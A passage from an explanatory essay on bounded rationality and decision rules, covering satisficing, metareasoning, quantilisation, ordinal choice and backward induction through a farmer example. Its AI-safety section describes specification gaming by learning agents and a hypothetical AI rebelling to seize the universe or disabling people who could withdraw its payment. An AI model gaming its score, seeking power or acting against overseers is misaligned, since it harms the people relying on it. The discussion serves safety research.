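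## Rules for agents with limited time and computing power

The rules so far apply to a finished table, but the agent also has to fill in the table and do the sums. Rice's expected utility is only 1 higher than the mixture's. If working this out takes the farmer an evening that is worth 2 units of utility to her, she would have done better to sow the mixture without calculating.

With three crops and one season, the calculation is easy. But suppose she plans four years ahead and lets each year's crop depend on the weather so far. She may then have to choose in any of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 situations, which gives 3⁴⁰ complete plans, or about 12 billion billion. She can avoid listing the plans by reasoning backwards from the last year, but the number of possible weather histories still triples with every year she adds.

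In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. He then searched for a good move instead of the best one, considering only moves that led to clearly won positions. This cut the search to fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

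### Stopping at a good enough act

Simon turned this into a general rule, now called *satisficing*. The farmer examines her options one at a time and takes the first that reaches her *aspiration level*, the lowest score she regards as satisfactory. Suppose her level is 45 and she would consider the crops in the order barley, mixture, rice. Barley scores only 40, so she moves on to the mixture, which scores 51. She sows it and never works out a score for rice. If she had thought of rice first, she would have sown rice. Her choice therefore depends on her aspiration level and the order in which crops occur to her, as well as on her beliefs and utilities.

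Simon's own version requires even less calculation. The agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and looks for an act that can lead only to satisfactory ones, so she needs no probabilities. With a level of 40, only barley passes, because the mixture can yield 20 and rice can yield 0. With a level of 45, no crop passes.

She can also set separate minimum levels for goods that she can't weigh against each other. If she wants a crop that scores at least 45 for its harvest and improves the soil at least half as much as barley does, the mixture qualifies, and she doesn't have to decide how much grain an improvement in the soil is worth.

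If an agent finds no satisfactory option, Simon expects her to lower her standard for what is satisfactory or look for more options. If satisfactory options are easy to find, her standard will tend to rise. Simon once gave students and friends a problem in which some choices could bring either a large profit or ruin, and found that they resisted choosing from his list of options and tried to invent safer ones.

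Whether satisficing is a rival to maximising depends on where the aspiration level comes from. Simon works out the best levels for someone selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. She should accept any offer higher than what she can expect to get by refusing it and choosing well afterwards. Suppose each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $10,000, $20,000 or $30,000, and she must sell by the third day. If she waits until the third day, she can expect $20,000, so on the second day she should hold out for more than that. This means she can expect about $23,300 if she refuses the first offer, so on the first day she should hold out for more than $23,300. Maximising expected utility over the whole search produces this same falling aspiration level.

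A similar calculation applies when she can return to earlier options but each new one costs c to examine. The best level v is the one at which another look is worth exactly what it costs:

c = expected value of max(X − v, 0),

where X is the score of the next option. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the right-hand side is (100 − v)² ÷ 200. A cost of 2 then gives a level of 80. A level of 45 would be right only if examining each crop cost about 15.

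However, both calculations require her to know how likely each offer or score is. Simon thought most sellers start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, without calculating probabilities. He denied that people generally know the costs of searching, so he would not have accepted that satisficers are implicitly solving the equation above.

Satisficing conflicts more sharply with expected utility maximisation once the search is over. A satisficer who accepts any score of at least 45 may sow the mixture even if she can see that rice scores 52, and it is hard to think of a reason to do so. Simon didn't defend this. He answered the objection that a seller should prefer $25,000 to $16,000 by saying that she may not have both offers at once, or that the extra money may matter little to her.

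### Treating calculation as an act

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about how to reason. They treated each computation as an act and valued it by how much it is expected to improve the final choice, minus the loss from the time it takes.

Suppose the farmer has worked out that barley scores 40 and the mixture 51. She hasn't calculated rice's score, but guesses that it is equally likely to be 43, 47, 52 or 54. Their average is 49, so if she stops now, she will sow the mixture. If she does the calculation, she has a one-in-four chance of gaining 1 by switching to rice and a one-in-four chance of gaining 3. Otherwise she keeps to the mixture and gains nothing. Her expected gain from the calculation is therefore 1, and she should do it if the time and effort it takes would lower her score by less than that.

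We valued the weather forecast in the same way, but the forecast gave her new information about the world, whereas rice's score follows from numbers she already has. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what an agent is certain of, so it does not allow her four guesses. A theory of metareasoning has to allow an agent to be uncertain about the results of sums.

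The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use similar ideas to study people, an approach they call *resource-rational analysis*. The researcher specifies a problem, the mental operations available for solving it, and the time and effort each one takes. The researcher then works out the best way to use those operations and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. For example, people who start from a rough guess and adjust it often stop too close to that guess. This can be a good use of limited effort if further adjustments would add too little accuracy to justify the extra time and effort.

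We can test the approach against an experiment in *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011). Participants chose from sets of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions. They could change their selection at any time, and the experimenters paid them according to their selection at a random moment, so they had a reason to switch as soon as they found something better. Their successive selections therefore showed how they searched. They regularly missed the best option. Most went through the options in sequence, switched when they found a better one, and stopped once the value of their selection reached a certain level. The estimated levels were as follows.

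| Options in the set | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

People accepted lower-value options when the sums were longer, as they should if each option takes more effort to evaluate. But they were choosier when the set was larger, which the search equation doesn't predict, since the value of evaluating one more option doesn't depend on how many remain after it. So people respond to the effort of thinking without following the best stopping rule. In other search tasks, too, people use thresholds but usually set them lower than would maximise their expected winnings.

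A researcher could account for the effect of set size by adding another mental cost. The danger in resource-rational analysis is that we can always construct an objective that a given pattern of behaviour maximises, as Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Like the farmer's supposed fear of drought, the added cost explains something only if it also fits what people do in other tasks.

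### Deciding how long to decide

The farmer also spent time estimating that calculating rice's score was worth 1. Perhaps she should first have decided whether to make that estimate, and before that, whether to spend time on that decision. In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk (1996) writes P for the original problem, F(P) for the problem of how much effort to spend on P, F²(P) for the problem of how much effort to spend on F(P), and so on without end. Savage suspected that treating calculation as an act would lead to such a regress. The higher problems are also usually harder. To choose a crop, the farmer needs three scores, but to choose the best amount of calculation, she needs to know what every possible calculation is likely to reveal.

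Conlisk advises economists to stop at F(P), since the later problems seem too convoluted to describe anybody's behaviour. In his model, a person starts with a rule of thumb that takes no effort, and the more effort she spends, the closer she tends to get to the best act. She chooses the amount of effort that maximises her expected payoff minus the cost of that effort. Conlisk concedes that somebody who can't solve P has no obvious way of solving F(P). She might learn the right amount of effort from experience, but only if she faces a long series of problems that all need about the same amount.

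Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, shows that if we continue the regress beyond every finite level, we get a model of how the agent perceives all her options, including every way of refining her perceptions. She must choose whichever option she perceives as best, so an economist can consistently describe a limited agent as an optimiser. This result doesn't help the farmer decide, because the farmer has no time to work through infinitely many levels.

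In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) proposes a more practical response, which is to judge her act and her deliberation separately. If she sows the mixture because checking rice would have cost 2, sowing rice would have been better by 1, but she was right not to check. She can also meet a standard for good deliberation without deliberating about it. Spending five minutes on small decisions and a week on large ones may be a good habit even if she has never calculated that it is. This stops the regress for people who already have good habits, but it doesn't help someone decide which habits to acquire.

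### Charging for departures from a default

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, put the cost of deciding into the rule of choice. Their agent has a *default distribution* Q, which gives the probability that she would choose each act without thinking. By thinking, she replaces it with a new distribution P, and she pays more the further P is from Q. She chooses P to maximise

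Σ P(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × Σ P(a) × log(P(a) ÷ Q(a)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of the act a and the logarithm is the natural one. The first sum is her expected utility if she picks an act according to P. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. The number β, called the *inverse temperature* after a quantity in physics, sets the price: the higher it is, the less she pays for departing from her default.

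Ortega and colleagues derive the logarithm by treating deliberation as random search. If an agent draws acts from her default until she hits a target set with probability p, she needs 1/p draws on average. They assume the effort of the search depends continuously on p alone and rises as p falls. They also assume effort adds up when she searches in stages, so that narrowing the options to a half, and then to a third of that half, takes as much effort as narrowing them to a sixth at once. If f(p) is the effort, then f(p × r) = f(p) + f(r), and only multiples of −log p satisfy these conditions.

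To find the best distribution, let

P\*(a) = Q(a) × exp(β × U(a)) ÷ Z,

where Z is the sum of Q(a) × exp(β × U(a)) over all the acts, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Then:

1. Taking logarithms and rearranging, U(a) = (1/β) × [log(P\*(a) ÷ Q(a)) + log Z].
2. If we put this in place of U(a), the quantity she maximises becomes (1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × Σ P(a) × log(P(a) ÷ P\*(a)).
3. The first term doesn't depend on P. The sum in the second is the divergence of P from P\*, which is never negative and is zero only if P = P\*. So P\* is the best distribution.

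Each act's probability is thus proportional to its default probability times an exponential of its utility. When the default is uniform, this is the *softmax* rule, which researchers also use to model noisy choice when inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.

For the farmer with a uniform default and β = 0.1, the exponentials are 54.6 for barley, 164.0 for the mixture and 181.3 for rice. Dividing each by their total gives the second row below.

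| β | Barley | Mixed | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 41% | 45% |
| 1 | 0% | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

As β falls to zero, she follows her default. As it grows without limit, she always sows rice, so expected utility maximisation is the case in which thinking carries no penalty. When β is 0.1, her expected utility is about 49.95, and subtracting a penalty of about 1.03 for departing from the default leaves 48.9. Always sowing rice would raise her expected utility to 52 but the penalty to 11. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) describes the same agent as maximising expected utility under a limit on the divergence. It also compares the rule with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a similar formula has a different interpretation.

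An agent can follow this rule by drawing an act from her default, accepting it with probability exp(β × (U(a) − U\*)), where U\* is the highest utility available, and drawing again if she rejects it. With β = 0.1, the farmer would always accept rice, accept the mixture nine times in ten and accept barley three times in ten. This is satisficing with an aspiration level that varies randomly from draw to draw, and she would need only about 1.4 draws on average. But she has to know that 52 is the highest score. If she knew only that no crop scores above 100, she would have to use 100 as U\*, and would need about 165 draws on average.

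How often she sows each crop depends heavily on the default probabilities. If she based them on her family's habits, with 0.9 for barley and 0.05 for each of the other crops, she would sow barley 74 per cent of the time. If she treated early and late rice as separate options and gave all four options the same default, she would sow rice 62 per cent of the time instead of 45 per cent, although nothing about the crops had changed. She can avoid this by dividing rice's original third between the two kinds, but she then needs a reason for giving each crop a third to begin with.

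It is also doubtful that the formula measures the effort of thinking. If somebody studies every crop for a month and then chooses as she would have from habit, the formula counts her effort as zero. Ortega and colleagues reply that the agent doesn't calculate the effort term. She tries to maximise utility and runs out of time at a moment she can't foresee, and to an observer it looks as if she had traded utility against effort. This avoids the regress, but it makes the formula a description of limited agents rather than a rule they could follow.

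The same mathematics can express how far an agent trusts her beliefs about the weather. Ortega and colleagues value an uncertain prospect at (1/β) × log Σ P(s) × exp(β × u(A, s)), where β may now be negative. For the crop table this gives:

| β for the weather | −∞ | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Mixed | 20 | 39.4 | 48.8 | 51 | 70 |
| Rice | 0 | 22.3 | 44.5 | 52 | 100 |

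When β is zero, the formula is expected utility, and at the two extremes of β it becomes the pessimist's rule and the optimist's rule. Between these extremes, the farmer moves from barley to the mixture to rice as her trust increases. But for any fixed β, she ranks the crops just as an expected utility maximiser with a differently curved utility function would, so the formula can't produce Allais's pair of answers.

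### Choosing from the best part of a trusted distribution

The exponential rule can still favour an act that the default almost never selects. Suppose one default act in a million scores 250 and all the others score 50. With β = 0.1, the agent chooses the rare act 99.8 per cent of the time. This could be disastrous if the act scores so highly only because somebody specified the utility function incorrectly. In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an AI system told only to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

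Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed *quantilisation* for such cases. The designer picks a fraction q and a trusted distribution over acts, such as how likely a human would be to perform each one. The agent ranks the acts by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1 it draws from the whole trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 its choice approaches the best act that the distribution allows. If the crops have equal trusted probabilities and q = 1/2, the top half consists of all of rice's third and half of the mixture's, so the agent sows rice with probability 2/3 and the mixture with probability 1/3.

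The advantage of quantilisation is that it limits harm without requiring knowledge of what the harm might be. Let D(a) be the probability of act a under the trusted distribution, P(a) its probability under quantilisation, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative.

1. An act outside the top fraction has P(a) = 0. An act wholly inside it has P(a) = D(a) ÷ q, and one on the boundary has less. So P(a) is never more than D(a) ÷ q.
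2. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all the acts, Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution. With q = 0.1, the agent would choose the one-in-a-million act with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

No method with the same guarantee can achieve more utility than quantilisation. If the limit has to hold for every possible kind of harm, it must hold when a single act does all the harm, so no act's probability can be more than D(a) ÷ q. Quantilisation gets the most utility under that restriction by giving the best acts as much probability as it allows.

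The limit is of little use if ordinary acts are already dangerous. If one in a hundred ordinary acts is catastrophic, an agent with q = 0.01 could cause a catastrophe every time without exceeding the limit. The limit also fails to help when ordinary acts have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 1,000 units and the other half has a hidden harm of 1,000 units, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful half happens to score higher on the written utility function, an agent with q = 1/2 will choose only harmful acts.

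*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilising gives the best guarantee when there is a limit to how much good the designer's utility function could have left out. If there is a limit only to how much harm it could have left out, either copying people or plain maximising gives a better guarantee. If there is no limit on either, only copying people gives any guarantee.

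Risks can also multiply when an agent quantilises repeated decisions separately. With q = 1/8, two such decisions can make a harmful pair of acts 64 times as likely, rather than 8 times. For example, a trading system might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1, then runs the record as a program after a million trades. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under a random default, but together the trades could produce any program of that length. The system could avoid this by quantilising over whole sequences, but that is much harder to compute. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for sequential decisions, but it assumes that total harm is the sum of the harms at each step, so it doesn't cover cases like this one.

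*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the problem of where a trusted distribution would come from, and warns that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. It also argues that a quantilising agent has no special reason to use quantilisation when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI's summary argues, more hopefully, that an agent based on human conduct would rarely hand its decisions over to a powerful maximiser, because people rarely do. That argument depends entirely on the distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) applies its argument about power-seeking to quantilisation with a uniform distribution, so choosing at random from the better acts is not a safeguard in itself.

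Carey tested the method in three simulated games, giving each learning program a misleading score and records of people playing. In one, a car had to cross a valley quickly, but its score depended on how far right it was. The program that maximised this score stayed on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, so the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and could collect points indefinitely.

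Quantilising achieved more of what the designer wanted than maximising did in all three games. But copying the human players did slightly better than quantilising in the car and pinball games. Quantilising clearly beat copying only in the robot game, at q = 0.01. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball, so the tests give little evidence that the guarantee is why the method works.

### Limiting optimisation in current AI systems

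Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly penalise a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that this penalty is the same divergence as in Ortega and Braun's rule. The penalty limits how far the model moves on average, but a high enough score can outweigh it, as the example of the one-in-a-million act shows.

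Another common method, best-of-n sampling, comes closer to quantilisation. The model produces n answers and a scoring program picks the best. An answer must be among the n to be picked, so its chance of being picked is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single try. Picking the best of 16 answers therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 16, the same limit as for quantilisation with q = 1/16.

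Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes keeping expected utility maximisation but changing the utility function. Suppose an AI system wants resources for making paperclips and has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the whole universe. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from rebelling, and it might not believe such an offer. But if a hundredth of the universe gave it nine tenths of the utility of the whole, a guaranteed share of less than a hundredth would be enough. Forethought is cautiously optimistic about training systems to be risk-averse in this way, because many different degrees of caution would work and developers can easily tell which choices to reward.

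One reader objected that a cautious system would rebel only once it was sure to win, so people would lose the warning that a failed rebellion gives. The reply on Forethought's page is that a system which reveals its aims in exchange for payment gives the same warning without the damage. A harder problem is that a cautious system still maximises expected utility. It won't risk losing a sure payment for a chance to control the universe, but it may go to great lengths to make the payment slightly more certain, for instance by disabling anyone who could withdraw it.

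## Orderings in place of numbers, and choice in games

Most of the rules for saving effort still need numbers, such as a score for each crop or a default probability for each act. Suppose the farmer has no such numbers. She thinks a normal year is more plausible than a dry or a wet one, but can't say by how much. She can rank the harvests in the crop table from worst to best, but can't say how far apart they are. The figures in the table then only mark places in her ranking, so we could replace 100 with 71 without changing the ranking.

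She can still plan for the most plausible weather alone, and so sow the mixture, as before. Van Benthem applies the same idea to an agent who thinks one of nature's two possible moves is more plausible than the other. She then needs preferences only over the outcomes of the more plausible move. The rule stops working when two kinds of weather are equally plausible and favour different crops.

### From single harvests to sets of harvests

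If normal and wet years are equally plausible and dry years less so, the mixture may bring 60 or 70, and rice may bring 55 or 100. The farmer can rank any two harvests, but to compare the crops she needs to *lift* that ranking from single harvests to sets of harvests. The optimist's rule, *best case*, and the pessimist's rule, *worst case*, are two such lifts. Under a third, *all against all*, one crop is better than another only if every harvest it may bring is better than every harvest the other may bring.

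The table shows which crops each lift permits, depending on which kinds of weather she takes seriously.

| Weather she considers | Best case | Worst case | All against all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Dry and normal | Mixed | Barley | any crop |
| Normal and wet | Rice | Mixed | mixed or rice |
| All three | Rice | Barley | any crop |

Farmers with the same beliefs and the same ranking of harvests can therefore sow different crops if they use different lifts, so each lift is a separate bridge law. In *Toward a Theory of Play*, van Benthem, Pacuit and Roy (2011) point out that defining rationality as "I do not play a move when I have another whose outcomes I prefer" leaves the choice of lift open, although the definition sounds complete.

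People's general preferences rarely fit the all-against-all lift. Liu (2008), in *Changing for the Better*, quotes Sven Ove Hansson's example of somebody who prefers orchestral music to chamber music and Baroque music to Romantic. If she preferred every orchestral piece to every chamber piece, and every Baroque piece to every Romantic one, she would have to prefer a Romantic symphony to a Baroque trio sonata and also the sonata to the symphony. She must mean something weaker, and might be comparing only the best pieces of each kind, which is consistent if her favourite piece is a Baroque concerto.

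All three lifts also ignore which weather produces which harvest. The mixture beats rice in both dry and normal years. But if the farmer considers only those years, the all-against-all lift still permits rice, because rice in a normal year beats the mixture in a dry one.

### How restrictive purely ordinal rules are

A better ordinal rule would compare the crops state by state. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013) examine one such rule in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*. Act A is at least as good as act B if A is at least as likely to match or beat B as B is to match or beat A. The rule needs only a ranking of outcomes and a ranking of events by likelihood. Suppose the farmer thinks any two kinds of weather together are more likely than the third. The mixture beats barley in normal and wet years and beats rice in dry and normal years, so she sows the mixture.

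Unfortunately, the rule can lead her round in a circle. Suppose she is choosing among three other crops.

| | Dry | Normal | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oats | good | fair | poor |
| Beans | fair | poor | good |
| Millet | poor | good | fair |

Oats do better than beans in two kinds of weather out of three, beans do better than millet in two, and millet does better than oats in two. Dubois and colleagues give a similar example with six states, in which each act in the cycle does better than the next with a probability of 5/9. They compare it to Condorcet's paradox, in which a majority of voters prefer A to B, a majority prefer B to C, and a majority prefer C to A. In the crop example, the kinds of weather correspond to the voters.

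They avoid the circle by having the agent rank each event by its most plausible state. To compare two crops, the farmer finds, for each crop, the most plausible weather in which it does better than the other, and prefers the crop whose weather is more plausible. If a normal year is the most plausible, she prefers millet to oats and oats to beans. Her strict preferences are now always transitive, though her indifference need not be. Apart from that exception, the rule satisfies Savage's first five axioms, including the Sure-Thing Principle.

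This solution has serious drawbacks. If one kind of weather is the most plausible, the rule ranks any two crops whose yields differ in that weather by those yields alone. It would rank a new strain of rice that yielded 61 in a normal year and nothing in any other above the mixture, even if the farmer would lose her farm after a failed harvest. If normal and wet years are equally plausible, the rule is instead too indecisive. Rice and the mixture then tie, and they still tie if a breeder raises rice's yield in a normal year from 55 to 59, although the farmer prefers the improved rice to the old.

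The ranking of events also conflicts with ordinary probabilities. Under this ranking, if a normal year is more plausible than a dry one and more plausible than a wet one, it must be more plausible than "dry or wet". But the farmer's original credences give a normal year a probability of 0.4 and "dry or wet" 0.6. The ranking fits probabilities only if each kind of weather is more probable than all the less plausible kinds together, as with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

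Dubois, Fargier and Perny show in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty* that there is little room for a better ordinal rule. If a preference between two acts must depend only on which does better in each state, the only form of rule left is one that compares the likelihood of the states favouring each act. If strict preference must also be transitive, the ranking of events must be of a kind that logicians use for default reasoning, in which we assume that things are normal until we learn otherwise. With two further conditions, unanimity and anonymity, the agent must judge events by their most plausible exceptions.

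A rule can escape these results by using more than such comparisons, as the worst-case lift does when it compares harvests across different kinds of weather. But Dubois and Fargier find in *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty* that the available rules are indecisive, too adventurous, or unable to distinguish many acts because their scale of values is too coarse. So even without exact numbers, the farmer needs some way to weigh gains against losses.

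### Backward induction

The farmer may also have beliefs about another person's choice. We can retell van Benthem's game between two players, A and E, as a story about the farmer and her neighbour. The farmer has one last bag of seed. She can eat it, which is worth 1 to her and 0 to her neighbour, or lend it to him. If she lends it, he can either grow it alone and keep the harvest, which is worth 0 to her and 100 to him, or farm it with her, which is worth 99 to each.

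*Backward induction* solves the game from the last move back to the first. The neighbour prefers 100 to 99, so he would keep the harvest. The farmer foresees this and prefers 1 to 0, so she eats the seed. Both do far worse than if she had lent the seed and he had shared the harvest.

The argument uses only the order of the payoffs, and it has the same weakness as other ordinal rules. If the farmer had a credence p that her neighbour would share, lending would be worth 99p to her, so she should lend the seed if p was above 1/99, or about 1 per cent. By considering only what she thinks he will most plausibly do, she ignores a small chance that could be worth taking.

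Van Benthem also shows that the procedure assumes both players see the game in the same way. In his version, each player also expects the worst when the other is indifferent. Suppose keeping the harvest were worth only 99 to the neighbour, the same as sharing it. If the farmer assumes the worst, she expects 0 from lending and eats the seed. If she assumes that he will favour her when he is indifferent, she expects 99 and lends it. On the all-against-all lift she may do either, because eating the seed is worth 1, which lies between 0 and 99.

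A promise can change the result by changing the payoffs. If the neighbour promises to share and has to pay a fine of more than 1 for breaking his word, he will prefer to share, so the farmer will lend him the seed. The neighbour ends up with 99 instead of 0 because he has made one of his own options worse.

### How players come to expect something

The farmer needs a belief about her neighbour before she can choose, and van Benthem and colleagues explain how she could form it. One move *dominates another in beliefs* if all the most plausible endings after the first are better for the player choosing than any of the most plausible endings after the second. This is the all-against-all lift, restricted to the endings the player finds most plausible. Their rationality condition requires that no player choose a move that another available move dominates in beliefs.

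The players think the game through before it starts, applying the condition repeatedly. Each time, they perform a *radical upgrade*: they rank every ending that satisfies the condition above every ending that violates it, and otherwise leave their ranking as it was. In the seed game it works like this:

1. At first they have no view about which ending is more plausible. Lending may bring the farmer 0 or 99, so eating the seed, which brings 1, does not yet dominate it.
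2. At the neighbour's turn, keeping the harvest brings him 100 and sharing brings 99. Keeping dominates sharing, so the players now rank "he keeps it" above "he shares".
3. The most plausible ending after lending is now the one that brings the farmer 0. Eating the seed dominates lending, so they rank "she eats it" above both of the other endings.

Another round would not change the ranking. Van Benthem and colleagues prove that in any finite game of this kind, the resulting ranking contains the backward induction solution. Many earlier justifications of backward induction assume that the players all believe in one another's rationality, whereas here the players acquire that shared belief by thinking about the game.

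The result depends on which condition the players apply. Under some other conditions, repeated upgrades make the ranking cycle forever. The procedure also never deletes an ending, so the players still regard "he shares" as possible, though implausible, and can reconsider it if the game takes an unexpected turn.

### After a move that the theory rules out

The following game, adapted from one of van Benthem's, has three turns.

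| Turn | Who chooses | Options (her payoff, his payoff) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farmer | stop (1, 0) or go on |
| 2 | Neighbour | stop (0, 5) or go on |
| 3 | Farmer | take (6, 4) or share (5, 7) |

At the last turn the farmer would take 6. The neighbour would then get only 4, so he would stop at his turn and get 5. That would leave the farmer with 0, so she should stop at once.

Suppose she goes on. The neighbour expected her to stop because he thought she was rational, and he expected her to take 6 at the end for the same reason. Backward induction led him to think a rational player would stop, so her move seems to undermine the assumption of rationality he needs to keep using it. He should stop if he still expects her to take 6, but go on if he thinks the chance that she will share is above one third.

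One response is to treat her move as a slip and keep assuming that she will be rational from now on. Robert Aumann's justification of backward induction assumes the players know that everyone will act rationally throughout the game. Dov Samet uses the term "rationality no matter what" for the form of this belief that players keep even about somebody who has never yet acted rationally. Assuming a slip is reasonable after a single odd move, but in a long game, a player who has gone on ten times in a row is probably not making ten separate mistakes.

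The neighbour can also keep assuming that the farmer is rational and reinterpret her earlier move. Van Benthem calls this rationalising, which means attributing to a player beliefs on which her move was not dominated. If the farmer went on, she must have hoped for more than 1, so she must have thought that her neighbour might go on too. On this reading she is rational but misjudged him, and she will still take 6 if she can. He should therefore stop, just as he would if her move were a slip.

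In other games, reinterpreting past moves changes what a player should do. Van Benthem and Klein's *Logics for Analyzing Games* discusses an example by Andrés Perea that can be told as a story about two farmers choosing fields. The first farmer can take a safe payoff of 3 or let the second farmer move. He can then take a safe 2, which leaves her with 0, or agree that each will go to the north or south field without knowing the other's choice. If both go north, they get 4 each. If both go south, they get 2 each. If they choose different fields, she gets 1 and he gets 0. Without further information, he may well prefer his safe 2. But if she has passed up 3, she must be hoping for 4, so she will go north, and he should agree and go north too.

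No belief can rationalise choosing an option that is worse than another whatever happens. If she chooses such an option, the neighbour may have to revise his view of what sort of player she is. In the three-turn game, he might decide that she is offering to cooperate and will reward him for going on, or that she goes on out of habit without thinking about the payoffs. Either view could lead him to go on.

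How he would revise his beliefs matters even if she never surprises him. Suppose she knows that he would interpret going on as an offer to cooperate. Then she can go on, let him do the same, and take 6 instead of the 1 she would get by stopping immediately. Going on would be rational for her, even though backward induction rules it out. So we cannot say what a rational player should do at the first turn until we know how the other player would interpret an unexpected move.

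### Describing the players as well as the game

Van Benthem concludes that we need a "theory of play", which describes the players as well as the rules and payoffs. He suggests that players differ in what they can remember, observe and infer, and in how they revise their beliefs. They also differ in how they balance information and evaluation, since some are more optimistic than others in pursuing their goals.

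This last difference directly affects the bridge law. If the farmer has no expectation about whether her neighbour will share, she will lend the seed if she is an optimist, because 99 is better than 1, and eat it if she is a pessimist, because 1 is better than 0.

Van Benthem admits that his proposal could become messy because there are so many possible kinds of player. He wants a small, simple classification. In 2011 he wrote that only "interesting bits and pieces" of the theory existed.

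### Chess players and the centipede game

Experimenters have studied backward induction with the *centipede game*, a longer game of the same kind. In a common six-turn version, two players alternately choose whether to stop or go on. The first player can stop at once and get $4, leaving $1 for the other. Each time somebody goes on, both amounts double and the other player can stop and take the larger one. If nobody ever stops, the first player gets $256 and the second gets $64. By backward induction, the first player should stop immediately, but in most experiments few people do.

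In 2009 the economists Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported an exception. They recruited highly ranked chess players, who are used to thinking several moves ahead, and 69 per cent of them stopped at the first turn, including all the grandmasters. In a separate laboratory experiment, students came closer to the backward induction solution when they played against chess players than when they played against other students. It seems that the students' expectations about their opponents had changed, since their own reasoning had presumably not improved.

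Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff failed to replicate the main result in 2011. Only about 4 per cent of their chess players stopped at the first turn, much like the students in earlier experiments. The chess players also played Race to 100. In one version, two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 89 can always win, because the opponent can then reach only 90 to 99. The same reasoning applies to 78, 67 and so on down to 1. Many of the chess players worked this out, but their performance was not systematically related to their choices in the centipede game.

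This suggests that the centipede game is a poor test of whether people can reason backwards. In Race to 100, a player who knows the winning totals doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do. In the centipede game, stopping at once is best only for somebody who is nearly sure that the other player would stop next. If the first player goes on and the second does too, the first can stop at the third turn with $16. If the second player stops instead, the first gets $2. For somebody who values money in proportion to its amount, going on is better than taking the $4 if the chance that the other player will go on is more than one in seven. The chess players in the two studies may therefore have reasoned equally well but expected different things of one another, though neither study establishes that this is why their results differ.

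## Intentions and plans as a third element

A player who looks several moves ahead has to form intentions about her own later moves as well as expectations about her opponent's. The crop table doesn't include intentions, and until the 1980s most philosophers thought it didn't need to. As van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) recount in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, the usual view was that beliefs and desires are basic and intentions reduce to them. For example, an intention to sow rice might just be a belief that one will sow it, where the belief itself helps cause the sowing.

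In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman (1987) argues that intentions are a separate kind of attitude from beliefs and desires. He treats them as parts of incomplete plans that people adopt early and fill in later.

### What an intention adds

Suppose the farmer decided last autumn to grow rice. According to Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), plans settle questions about the future, raise problems of means, and limit the solutions to those problems. The farmer no longer has to decide which crop to sow, but she does have to work out how to get water to the field by May. She could hire a digger in the first week of April, but she already intends to be at her sister's wedding that week, so she rules this out without weighing the two options against each other.

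Preferring something, unlike intending it, doesn't require a person to plan for it. A farmer could prefer rice to every other crop and never think about water. She can also want to grow both rice and barley on her only field, but she can't reasonably intend to do both if she knows that the field has room for only one. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes another of Bratman's requirements, that somebody who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up.

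The difference is clearest when two options tie. Suppose rice and the mixture both have an expected utility of 50, so the farmer's beliefs and preferences favour neither. Her brother is going to market for seed while she prepares the field, and the harvest will be worth only 30 if the seed doesn't suit the field. If each picks a crop by tossing a coin, their choices will differ half the time and the harvest will be worth 40 on average. If she decides on rice and tells him, the average rises to 50.

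Once she has decided, they can both believe that the field will be under rice, which neither could have believed before. The decision doesn't make rice any better than the mixture. She can also use this belief to coordinate with her own later choices, for example by hiring diggers in March because she expects to sow rice in May.

### Goals that persist
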